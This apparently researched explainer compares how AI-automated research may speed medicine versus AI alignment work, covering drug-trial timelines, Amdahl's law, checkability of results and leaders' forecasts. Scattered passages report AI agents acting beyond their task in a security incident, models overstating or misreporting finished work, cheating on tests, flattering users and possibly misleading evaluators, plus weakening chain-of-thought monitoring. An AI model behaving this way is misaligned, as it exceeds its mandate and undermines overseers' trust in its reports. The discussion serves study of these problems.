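# Which fields gain first from AI-automated research: medicine, AI safety and alignment

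## What automated research is, and what counts as a gain

Automated research is research in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems carry out steps that human researchers used to do, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing data. A scientist may hand over one programming task and check the code an hour later, or a team may set a question and leave software to work on it for days. Companies that build the most capable AI systems already use them in their own research, and they expect the same systems to speed up medicine and the work of making AI safe. A laboratory can run ten times as many experiments without curing anyone, so which field gains first depends partly on the technology and partly on what counts as a gain.

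### From language model to research agent

A language model learns from a very large collection of writing to predict the next piece of text. A reasoning model is a language model further trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, until it works through a problem in steps before answering. This training usually uses problems with checkable answers, such as a mathematics exercise with a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model writes out many attempts, a checker marks the final answers, and training adjusts the model so that the kinds of working that led to right answers become more likely. Researchers call the written working a chain of thought.

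In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dates the company's confidence in this method to an internal project in mid-2023. Three years later, he writes, reasoning models operate computers, collaborate with people and with each other, and carry out research projects. He adds that current training improves easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure, which is roughly what one would expect of a method that depends on having something to check.

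To turn a reasoning model into an agent, developers connect it to tools. The model writes a command, for instance to run a script or search a database. Other software executes it, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. This loop can go on for hours or days, long enough to build an experiment, find out why it crashed and run it again. Because a model is a file, anyone with enough computers can run many copies at once. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a growing number of the company's researchers run four or more agents simultaneously. The company says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research used far more agents in the project behind *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover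 new leads in biological data*, which searched data from millions of brain cells for connections worth following up.

Plenty of AI in science does not work this way. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, only predicts the structure of proteins. Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note in *A new golden age of discovery* that determining one structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000, while the AlphaFold database offers 200 million predicted structures for free. That is a very large saving, but AlphaFold is an instrument that a person or an agent can use. It does not choose the protein or decide what to do with the structure. A claim that "AI" found a drug may refer to an instrument like this or to an agent.

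### The steps of research

AI can take over some steps of a research project without taking over the rest. The table below uses two projects as examples, an invented one in medicine and one in alignment that takes its question from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. In that paper, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents at the AI company Anthropic work on how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker model.

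| Step | Medicine | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | What kills nerve cells in Parkinson's disease? | How can a weak teacher train a stronger model? |
| Forming a hypothesis | Cells die sooner when a certain gene is inactive | The strong model learns more if it sees only the answers of which the teacher is confident |
| Designing and running the experiment | Switch the gene off in some cultured cells and leave it on in others | Train one copy on all the teacher's answers and another on the confident ones |
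| Analysing it | Compare survival and rule out chance and contamination | Score both copies on questions with known answers, over several runs |
| Judging what it means | Decide whether the effect would hold in a living brain, and whether a drug could exploit it | Decide whether the method would still work with human teachers and a far more capable model |

In the brain-cell project, the agents worked mostly on analysis because the data already existed. After people had picked the question, the agents that Wen and colleagues built proposed ideas, ran experiments and revised them, which covers the middle of the table.

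The research group Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. Its paper *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are the group's own judgement, which it describes as quite subjective. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into these phases and found that every category had grown between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

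### What each field tries to produce

Medicine is meant to help people live longer and suffer less. Its products include drugs, vaccines, diagnostic tests and surgical methods. Drugs have an especially well-documented path from idea to patient.

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from AI systems. It produces tests for dangerous abilities, monitors that watch what a system does, security measures, and safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Alignment is the part of AI safety that aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend and value. An alignment researcher has to deliver both a training method and a reason to believe it worked.

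Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether a system tries to do the task it is given, from value alignment, which is whether it keeps to broad principles when instructions conflict or the situation is new. Value alignment worries him more in the long run because no training process can cover every situation. He gives an example from a 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of their training.

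Medicine has a settled procedure for finding out whether a product works, but alignment has no equivalent. Pachocki writes that the field lacks a satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations, and that OpenAI's main check, monitoring chains of thought for misaligned reasoning, is becoming less reliable as models improve.

### How a drug reaches patients

Drug development usually starts with a target, the molecule in the body, most often a protein, that the drug should act on. Chemists or biologists then look for a molecule that acts on the target without doing too much harm elsewhere. Griffin and colleagues put the number of possible small-molecule drugs above 10^60. Researchers test the best candidates on cells and animals. Before any trial in people, a developer in the United States must send the animal data, manufacturing details and trial plan to the Food and Drug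 Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to review them, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research.

Three phases of human trials follow. This table's information on participants and purposes comes from the FDA. The average durations (2011 to 2020) and success rates (2014 to 2023) come from Nuijten and van Gelder (2026), in *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, who took them from earlier studies.

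| Stage | Participants | Purpose | Average duration | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Safety and dose | 2.3 years | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | First signs of benefit; side effects | 3.6 years | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Benefit at scale; rarer side effects | 3.3 years | 55% |
| Regulator's review | None | Decision on approval | 1.3 years | 92% |

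The durations add up to 10.5 years, and the success rates multiply to 6.7%, or about one drug in fifteen. The FDA gives different rates for the separate phases (about 70%, 33%, and 25 to 30%), but these multiply to nearly the same overall rate.

Other estimates of the time are somewhat lower. In *Accelerating Drug Development*, a white paper from the health-data company IQVIA, Smith, Hart and colleagues followed individual drugs from the start of Phase 1 to their first approval anywhere in the world. The median was about 8 years for drugs approved between 2020 and 2024, excluding those for COVID-19. The fastest case they describe, the lung cancer drug sotorasib, took about 2.8 years. So a molecule that enters Phase 1 in 2027, if it is among the few that succeed, would typically be approved between 2035 and 2038.

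The years before Phase 1 are harder to measure because nobody records when an idea began. In *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups*, which covers only nine companies, the median time from a company's first financing to Phase 1 was 5.1 years. In *Timelines of translational science*, the median time from the start of the underlying basic research to a first approved drug was 36 years, with clinical trials accounting for about 8. An AI system that finds molecules faster shortens the years just before Phase 1, and one that improves basic biology shortens the decades before that, but neither shortens the trials by itself.

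The FDA long expected evidence from two large controlled trials before approving a drug. In February 2026, two senior FDA officials, Prasad and Makary (2026), announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the default would now be one such trial plus confirmatory evidence. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials had raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. The change could bring some drugs to patients sooner without any help from AI, so anyone comparing approval times before and after 2026 will have to allow for it.

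### Early history of the automated alignment researcher

The idea of using AI to do alignment research is older than the agents that now attempt it. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, set it out with two colleagues in *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022). They thought it very difficult to find a solution that would work for AI of any capability, so they proposed the more modest aim of building a system that can make faster and better progress on alignment than people can, and having it help align its successors. Leike called such a system an "alignment MVP", after the minimal viable product in software, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith later used the term in *Can we safely automate alignment research*.

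Much of the proposal rests on the claim that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. If so, human researchers can move from doing the work to reviewing it. Leike and his colleagues also noted that the plan could fail if the least capable model useful for alignment research is already too dangerous to run unless properly aligned, because it would then arrive too late to help.

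In July 2023, OpenAI committed in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". It aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, led the team.

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike told Filan that he expected AI to take over research task by task rather than person by person. He thought AI would have to do at least 99% of the tasks to multiply research output ten- or a hundredfold. He expected ordinary machine-learning work, such as coding an experiment and reading the results, to be automated whatever his team did. Deciding which experiments would help people oversee AI was specific to alignment, and he wanted the team to concentrate on automating that. Filan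 objected that a system good enough for such work would need creativity, planning and a deep understanding of misalignment, and that anyone who had managed to align it might have few problems left for it to solve. Leike replied that the order in which models acquire these skills is an empirical question.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. Leike then joined Anthropic, where he is one of Wen's co-authors.

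### Three levels of gain

People who say that AI has sped up a field may mean more activity, a new result or a better outcome in the world.

Activity is the volume of work, measured in experiments, lines of code or papers. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. Such figures are easy to collect, but the company cautions that they are hard to interpret because nobody knows how closely the amount of code or the number of experiments tracks progress.

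A new result is something people did not know or could not do before and that survives checking. For example, another laboratory confirms a protein's role in a disease, or a new training method beats older ones on a test its inventors had not seen.

An outcome is a change outside the laboratory, such as patients recovering or living longer, or models in public use deceiving their users less often. Many results never lead to one. Going by the Phase 2 figure above, nearly three quarters of the drugs that pass a first human trial fail at the next. A good Phase 3 trial is the result closest to an outcome, since it measures benefit in patients. Drugs can be approved before that stage. The FDA approved sotorasib because tumours shrank in a Phase 2 trial, and required further trials to confirm the benefit. An alignment method can also fail to produce an outcome if it works on a small research model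 but not on the large one that the public uses, or if no company adopts it.

At each level, AI may account for only part of the gain. Its counterfactual contribution is what a group achieves with AI beyond what it would have achieved without it in the same time. Suppose a laboratory using AI agents finds three promising molecules in a year and would otherwise have found two. The contribution is one molecule, even if the agents worked on all three. If the laboratory would have found the third molecule about four months later without the agents, the lasting gain is the time saved.

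Comparing research with and without AI is difficult because nobody can observe the same year without it. Experiments at OpenAI increased as its coding agent came into wider use, but the company's computing power also grew significantly over the period, which allows more experiments even without agents. Claims about outcomes have the same problem. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits advances that the company had pursued for a long time. If he is right, that is a better outcome, but he does not say how much of the work agents did. The most direct way to isolate AI's effect is to give AI tools to some researchers at random and not others. That is feasible for a task that takes an afternoon or a month, but much less so for a drug that takes ten years to develop.

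## Theory: why some fields should gain before others

How soon a field benefits from automated research should depend on four things: how well people can check a result, how fast feedback comes, how much of the work is physical or involves human subjects, and how much effort AI companies put in. These do not all favour the same field. Alignment experiments run on computers and can finish within hours, but it is hard to tell whether a good result means that a model is safe. Medical research is slow, but a large trial gives a fairly clear answer.

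### Checking results

Anyone who can score an AI system's work can train the system on the scores. Even without training, they can try different tools and instructions and keep whatever works. Both methods depend on telling good work from bad, which is the basis of Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that follow his. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well. Many tasks fall in between.

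Some fuzzy tasks cause little trouble. It is hard to write down what makes a picture show a bus, but people recognise buses reliably, so a model can learn from their labels. The difficult tasks are those that Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute call hard-to-supervise, where human judgement is systematically wrong. In the nineteenth century, most physicists accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. A model trained in 1880 to win physicists' approval would have learned to defend it. Physicists corrected the mistake because experiments could expose it. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to verify, have been worse at correcting their mistakes.

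Anthropic's TASTE test gives some evidence of how much experts agree about alignment research. It uses 92 pairs of proposals for safety experiments, and the task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though its staff deliberately looked for cases on which people agree. AI can be trained on judgements like these, but the signal is noisy.

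Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite a good part of a year's work on scalable oversight (methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided). Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a related problem in everyday use, in which models oversell their work and stop early while reporting that they have finished, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Published test scores can hide this. *Benchmarking real work* points out that tasks convenient for testing are often also convenient for training, so the scores tend to overstate what models can do in general.

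Dividing research into crisp and fuzzy tasks may also be too simple. In automated red teaming, one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour in another, and the task looks crisp because the output is a count of failures. Bowkis and colleagues note that the agent still has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to read an ambiguous response. A field can therefore have many tasks that look crisp and still depend on judgement throughout.

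### Carlsmith's three kinds of domain

Carlsmith applies the same idea to whole areas of research, and sorts them by how people evaluate the work.

"Number go up" domains have a precise measure to improve, such as how well a model predicts the next word of internet text. Much of capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable, benefits from measures like this.

Normal empirical science, such as biology or physics, also produces numbers, but researchers have to answer the fuzzier questions of whether an experiment was worth doing and how to interpret it. Carlsmith thinks science has still made clear progress on these questions because experiments test predictions and people are fairly good at checking mathematics. He finds work harder to evaluate in fields where these checks are weak. Neuroscientists, for instance, have limited access to the living brain, and economists often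 cannot run controlled experiments.

Conceptual research deals with questions that neither experiment nor proof can settle. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism. People form views by thinking and arguing but can never check them against a known answer, so disagreements last a long time.

Alignment research includes all three. Reducing how often a model cheats on programming tests means improving a number. Working out why it cheats is normal science. Deciding what a much more capable model might do, or whether a safety case holds together, is largely conceptual. Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical part first and using it to make the conceptual part easier to automate. Agents could run many experiments on scalable oversight, including on methods that no person had thought of but that people can test once proposed. They could also greatly expand interpretability research,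 which studies what happens inside a model, and measure how models trained on work that people can check behave on work that people cannot check.

This would help because people can evaluate research by examining the process that produced it as well as the output. A reader may trust a textbook, for example, because its authors are competent and honest. Where people cannot judge an AI system's philosophical argument directly, evidence about how the system works and how it has behaved elsewhere might justify some trust. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building the "alignment MVP" Leike proposed takes mostly empirical work of the kind researchers already do.

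The weak point is the step from what people can check to what they cannot. That step relies on knowing how training carries over to new situations, and Pachocki admits that the field has no satisfactory theory of this. Carlsmith acknowledges that a model could also spoil the evidence by deliberately misleading its evaluators. But he suggests that conceptual research might be easier to automate than empirical research, since nobody has to wait for an experiment. In April 2025, he already found the best models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

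### Feedback and the physical world

A result can be easy to check but take years to arrive. One of Carlsmith's examples is whether a business strategy made money. That is a clear measure, but anyone training a model on it would wait a long time for each data point and collect few of them. Survival in a cancer trial has the same drawback.

The delay matters most when each experiment depends on the one before. If each test takes an hour, a researcher could in principle run more than 8,000 rounds in a year. If each round takes a week of cell culture, the number falls to about 50, and with three months of animal work it falls to four. An agent that thinks a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait just as long for the cells to divide.

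Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worked through this problem in an essay on what very capable AI could achieve. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asks in the same spirit what becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful. He lists five limits:

- The outside world moves at its own speed, and cells, animals and hardware take time.
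- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very intelligent observer could predict them only slightly better.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the need not to harm anyone.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

He thinks the first three matter most in biology, and that human constraints become important once clinical trials begin. The problem with the data is mainly its quality. An experiment may measure thousands of proteins without showing which cells they came from, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect.

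Amodei is nevertheless optimistic about biology. He argues that more than half of the field's progress comes from major discoveries, perhaps one a year, that are usually new ways to measure or alter living things. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. He also believes that most of these discoveries are independent, so many copies of a capable AI could pursue them at once. He guesses that the rate of discovery could rise at least tenfold, but doubts it could rise a hundredfold, because some experiments have to follow others and not all will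 work the first time.

The argument relies on successes such as CRISPR, whose promise is easy to see in hindsight. Ideas that looked just as promising but led nowhere are much harder to count. The argument also assumes an AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing people or robots in the laboratory. A system that only analyses existing data would leave most of the five limits in place.

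### The cost of a slow step

A simple formula shows how much a slow step matters. Let p be the share of a project's time that AI accelerates and s the factor by which that part becomes faster. The whole project then speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The first term in the brackets is the time that stays the same, and the second is the time the accelerated part still takes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

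Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with 4 for discovery and 8 for trials and approval. These numbers are illustrative, though 8 years is close to the median that Smith and colleagues found for the clinical stage. If discovery becomes ten times faster, it takes 0.4 years and the total falls to 8.4 years, an overall speed-up of 1.43 times. Even if discovery were instantaneous, trials and approval would still take 8 years.

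Suppose an alignment project lasts 10 months, again with invented numbers. The team spends 4 months building and running a new training method meant to make models more honest. It spends the other 6 judging whether the models had merely recognised the test, whether the effect appears in other models, and whether it would hold in a more capable one. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project still takes 6.4 months. If the first part had taken 9 months and judging only 1, the same speedup would have cut the project to 1.9 months.

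| Illustrative project | Time AI accelerates | Time left as it was | Total after a tenfold speed-up | Overall speed-up | Limit if that part took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years | 1.43 | 8 years |
| Alignment, slow judging | 4 months | 6 months | 6.4 months | 1.56 | 6 months |
| Alignment, quick judging | 9 months | 1 month | 1.9 months | 5.26 | 1 month |

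Leike writes that decisions based on research taste take up only a very small fraction of the time his team spends on alignment research. If judging is equally quick, the last row is the better guide, at least for now. But judging takes up a larger share of the project as the rest gets faster. In that row, it goes from 10% to just over half. Agents may also produce more results to judge. If they produced ten new methods and each took six months to judge, a single team would need five years to judge them all.

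The formula describes how long one project takes, but not how many projects succeed. A company that finds ten good molecules instead of one could test them all at the same time, if it can pay for the trials and recruit enough patients. It would still wait 8 years, but it might end up with more drugs.

The 8 years of trials may shrink as well. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work, since small benefits take large studies to detect. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. He points out that mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 won approval in nine months, though they were a favourable case because infections were common and trials could count them quickly. A trial of a drug meant to slow Alzheimer's disease has to wait for untreated patients to get worse. Still,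 halving the length of the trials in the example would save 4 years, as much as making discovery instantaneous.

### What economists mean by weak links

Stanford economist Charles Jones makes the same point about whole economies in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He observes that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones calls the slow tasks weak links. If every task is necessary, the scarcest one limits output however abundant the others become.

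Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened. The estimate is rough because they relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they themselves describe as heroic.

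In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, models a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines and other non-labour inputs. If all of these became infinitely productive, the laboratory would progress 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives a factor of 1.5 for a third of the work, and the laboratory gains another factor of 1.5 by spending the money it saves on the remaining tasks. Medicine would miss some of that second gain, because extra spending can speed up patient recruitment but cannot shorten a five-year follow-up. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, with microscopes, buildings and materials making up the rest, the overall factor would be 1.44.

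Taking over human tasks makes a much bigger difference. Under the same assumptions, handing a quarter of them to infinitely capable machines would make progress at most 4 times faster, and handing over 90% would make it up to 225 times faster. A tenfold gain requires machines to take over about half. These figures depend on how much a slow task holds up the others. Jones takes his value for this from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which measured how differences between collaborators affected their joint work. Nobody has yet properly estimated this value for AI. Jones expects very large gains where thinking is nearly all of the work, as in pure mathematics or software design, but thinks gains may be modest in drug development and particle physics.

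In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to these weak links, which economists treat as serious constraints. Benjamin Jones and Amodei disagree less than that suggests. Both would expect little from a brilliant system that does a few research tasks and a great deal from one that does most of them. They differ on how many tasks in biology AI will remain unable to do.

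### Where companies direct their effort

The skills of AI systems also depend on what developers work on. Carlsmith notes that models are generally much better at tasks that people have tried hard to improve them on, for instance by collecting examples, building tools and fixing many small problems. Alignment starts at a disadvantage because it is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts to give feedback. Biology has a long record and obvious commercial demand, and Carlsmith expects companies to put a lot of effort into automating it.

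Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with additional focus, but does not prioritise this because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. OpenAI has a separate goal of spreading the benefits of scientific progress, which would include new therapies, but Pachocki calls automated AI research and alignment by far the most urgent work.

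He does not say how much money or computing power each goal receives, and other companies may choose differently. His statement is still useful because two of the factors, ease of checking and effort, predict different outcomes for mathematics. He says training favours easily measured skills, and proofs are among the easiest research results to check. If mathematics stays ahead of fields to which OpenAI gives more attention, that would suggest that ease of checking matters more than effort.

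### Alignment with capabilities research, or after it

OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. One argument for this plan is that general AI research and alignment research use much the same skills. An agent that can write training code, run an experiment and find out why it failed can do so for either purpose. Pachocki adds that past advances in alignment and monitoring were closely tied to general progress in AI. Training models on human ratings of their answers advanced alignment and was also key to making the early AI assistants. Reasoning models made it possible to monitor chains of thought.

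Another reason for hope, according to Carlsmith, is that companies have strong incentives to fix models that cheat on tests or flatter their users, since these problems also cause trouble in capabilities research and commercial products. But he doubts that these incentives are enough, because errors in other fields may do less harm and the solutions may arrive only after capabilities have moved far ahead.

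Bowkis and colleagues attribute the difference to what researchers can measure. A capabilities team trains a model, tests it on a benchmark, changes the training and tests again, and the benchmark is usually close to what the team wants. An alignment team wants to know whether a very capable model would do something harmful if it had the chance. Because the team can't safely give the model that chance, it relies on substitutes such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker models, and has to judge how much it can infer from them. In most fields researchers discover mistaken judgements through later work, but in alignment people might discover them only after releasing a dangerous system.

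Leike answers that people have already made much of alignment research measurable. One measure he cites in *Alignment is not solved* is how much of the gap between a weak teacher and the best possible student a training method closes. Another comes from audits in which one AI system tries to draw bad behaviour out of another. He calls these audits very imperfect, but the best measure of alignment so far. He also argues that the automated researcher only has to be about as good as a human one, so people will still be able to understand its work.

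Both sides accept that agents can do the programming and run the experiments. They disagree about how much of the remaining judgement people can replace with measurement before models become too capable for anyone to follow their work. Leike observes that judgement takes little time, but this does not settle the disagreement, because a decision made in an afternoon can determine whether a company releases a dangerous model.

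Timing matters because alignment research could speed up a lot and still fall behind capabilities research. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith compares the capability of the most powerful system a developer has built with the level of capability the developer knows how to make safe. Roughly, the alignment problem is to keep the first below the second. If AI sped up capabilities research 5.26 times and alignment research 1.56 times, as in the last two rows of the table, alignment researchers would work faster than before, but the first level would still rise relative to the second. Charles Jones raises a related worry that weak links delay benefits but may bring risks forward. Curing a disease requires every step to work, whereas someone with an AI that is superhuman only at software could use it to break into a bank or a virology laboratory.

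### The order to expect

The table ranks the main kinds of work by how soon the four factors suggest AI will produce new results. The ratings are rough judgements. Finding security flaws ranks high because an attack on a test system either works or fails.

| Kind of work | How checkable | Feedback | Physical work or human subjects | Company effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and software | Very | Minutes to days | Almost none | High for software, lower for mathematics |
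| Finding security flaws | Very | Minutes to days | Little | High |
| Capabilities research | Mostly | Hours to months | Little beyond computers | Very high |
| Alignment work with a good measure | Fairly | Hours to weeks | Little beyond computers | High |
| Drug discovery before human trials | Fairly | Weeks to years | A lot | Moderate |
| Proven new treatments | Very, after large trials | Years | Nearly all | Moderate |
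| Showing that a highly capable model is aligned | Poorly | Perhaps none that is safe | Little | High, but with few experts |

Alignment should therefore produce new results before medicine produces new treatments. The last two rows, which cover outcomes, could easily change places, because alignment has no equivalent of a Phase 3 trial. Even if medicine gains later, it could prove its gains before alignment does.

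Several findings would count against this order. If drugs discovered with AI are approved before agents produce alignment methods that beat human ones on tests withheld until the method is finished, slow feedback matters less than it seems. If such drugs get through human trials in far less than 8 years because they work so well, Amodei is right that much of the delay comes from weak drugs. If methods that agents develop on small models regularly fail on the models the public uses, the fourth row is too high, because the measure was not a good one. And if experts who usually disagree all judge that AI advances conceptual alignment research as quickly as the measurable kind, checkability is a poor guide to which field gains first.

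## Predictions by laboratory leaders and expert panels

The order that the four factors suggest is one forecast among several. Heads of AI companies expect cures for most diseases within about ten years. Several prominent drug developers do not, and expert panels fall in between. A few of the forecast dates have passed. So far, forecasters have tended to underestimate the speed of progress in mathematics and programming and to overestimate it for drugs in patients.

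### Cures within ten years

In his October 2024 essay, Amodei predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10 years. That period begins when "powerful AI" arrives, meaning systems far more capable than those of the time, so the prediction has no calendar date. If such AI arrived in 2027, the period would end between 2032 and 2037.

Amodei has since given shorter versions with dates. In September 2026 he said that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). In a video that Anthropic released on 10 November for investors in its coming share sale, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be history in "less than a decade", according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. EconoTimes'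 *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the 2024 essay had different goals for the four diseases and made the timeline depend on powerful AI.

Anthropic was offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $60 billion, and a chief executive addressing investors has a reason to stress the most attractive outcome. The forecast may still be right, and Amodei had argued for something similar at length two years earlier.

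The deadline is tight, however. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) gives a median of 8.3 years for the clinical development of innovative drugs, and 12 to 15 years for the whole path from research to approval. At that median pace, a drug approved by November 2036 would have to enter its first human trial by the summer of 2028. OpenAI also cites an estimate that AI tools could shorten the clinical phase by more than 20%. A 20% cut would move the latest starting date to early 2030. So the drugs needed to make Amodei's forecast true must already be in trials or enter them within about three years, unless they work so well that the trials can be much shorter. After approval, they would still have to reach patients.

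Demis Hassabis, who heads both Google DeepMind and its drug-design spin-off Isomorphic Labs, has made some predictions that are more specific than others. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as thinking that "one day maybe we can cure all disease", which no event could prove wrong. Financial Express reports that he has also spoken of curing all diseases within the next decade and of cutting drug discovery from ten years to a few weeks. Discovery could become that fast without all diseases being cured in a decade, because new drugs would still need clinical trials.

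### First human trials at Isomorphic Labs

Hassabis also made a much more modest prediction in 2025, that Isomorphic would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*.

In August, The Pharma Letter reported that several of Isomorphic Labs' drug candidates were in the final studies that regulators require before a first trial. Nobody had yet taken one, but the company still expected to apply for permission and begin testing in people by the end of the year. On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new investment and positive results from preclinical work, which it described as "setting the stage for clinical entry". The FDA's review takes 30 days, so the company would have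 to apply by the start of December to begin an American trial in 2026.

Hassabis therefore missed the first date by at least ten months, and the second is less than four weeks away. The delay does not seem to have deterred investors. The new money brought the total Isomorphic has raised to $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

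A delay of a year is ordinary in drug development. Isomorphic launched in November 2021, so a first trial at the end of 2026 would come about five years later. In the study of nine American start-ups mentioned earlier, the median time from first financing to Phase 1 was 5.1 years. The comparison is loose, since those companies made biologics and Isomorphic spent much of its time building software. Still, Isomorphic is one of the best-equipped companies in the field, and it has not so far reached patients any sooner than usual.

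### Why drug developers doubt the forecasts

Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of the American drug company Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called the ten-year predictions "complete BS". According to NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer's To Be Cured In 10 Years?*, he said that an evaluation of around 50 AI companies, covering 10,000 compounds, found none that had independently produced a working drug.

His test is demanding, because an AI system that helped chemists find a good molecule a year sooner would fail it despite having made a contribution. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) found that no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026. This is also weak evidence that AI has not contributed, because a molecule that entered Phase 1 in 2020 would typically be approved around 2028, however good the AI that found it.

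Another sceptic, David Siderovski, a pharmacologist who has worked with AI drug companies, told Fortune (2025) that drug development takes ten years because regulators intentionally built in hurdles to make sure drugs are safe and effective. Companies that use AI usually speed up only one small part of the process, such as finding a drug-like molecule. This objection applies however capable AI becomes, unless regulators change the hurdles or drugs become good enough to clear them faster.

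Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, sees the difficulty as arising earlier, in basic biology. He edits a trade publication on drug discovery and is optimistic that AI will bring better drugs sooner, but says that curing most diseases in ten years is "just not going to happen". He thinks too much about biology is still unknown, and that even a superintelligent system could not work it out from existing knowledge. Amodei also counts missing data as a limit, but expects AI to invent better ways of measuring living things. The two probably disagree mainly about whether AI can do this.

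The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the cardiologist Eric Topol doubt that current systems understand biology, or reason about cause and effect, well enough to deliver major breakthroughs consistently. Better models could resolve that objection but would not resolve Siderovski's. NDTV Profit also mentions the "war on cancer" of the 1970s, which raised hopes of rapid progress that medicine has yet to fulfil.

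Drug executives also have interests, since established drug companies compete with AI start-ups for investment. Their experience comes from a system in which development has always been slow, but they know more than AI companies about why drugs fail.

### OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

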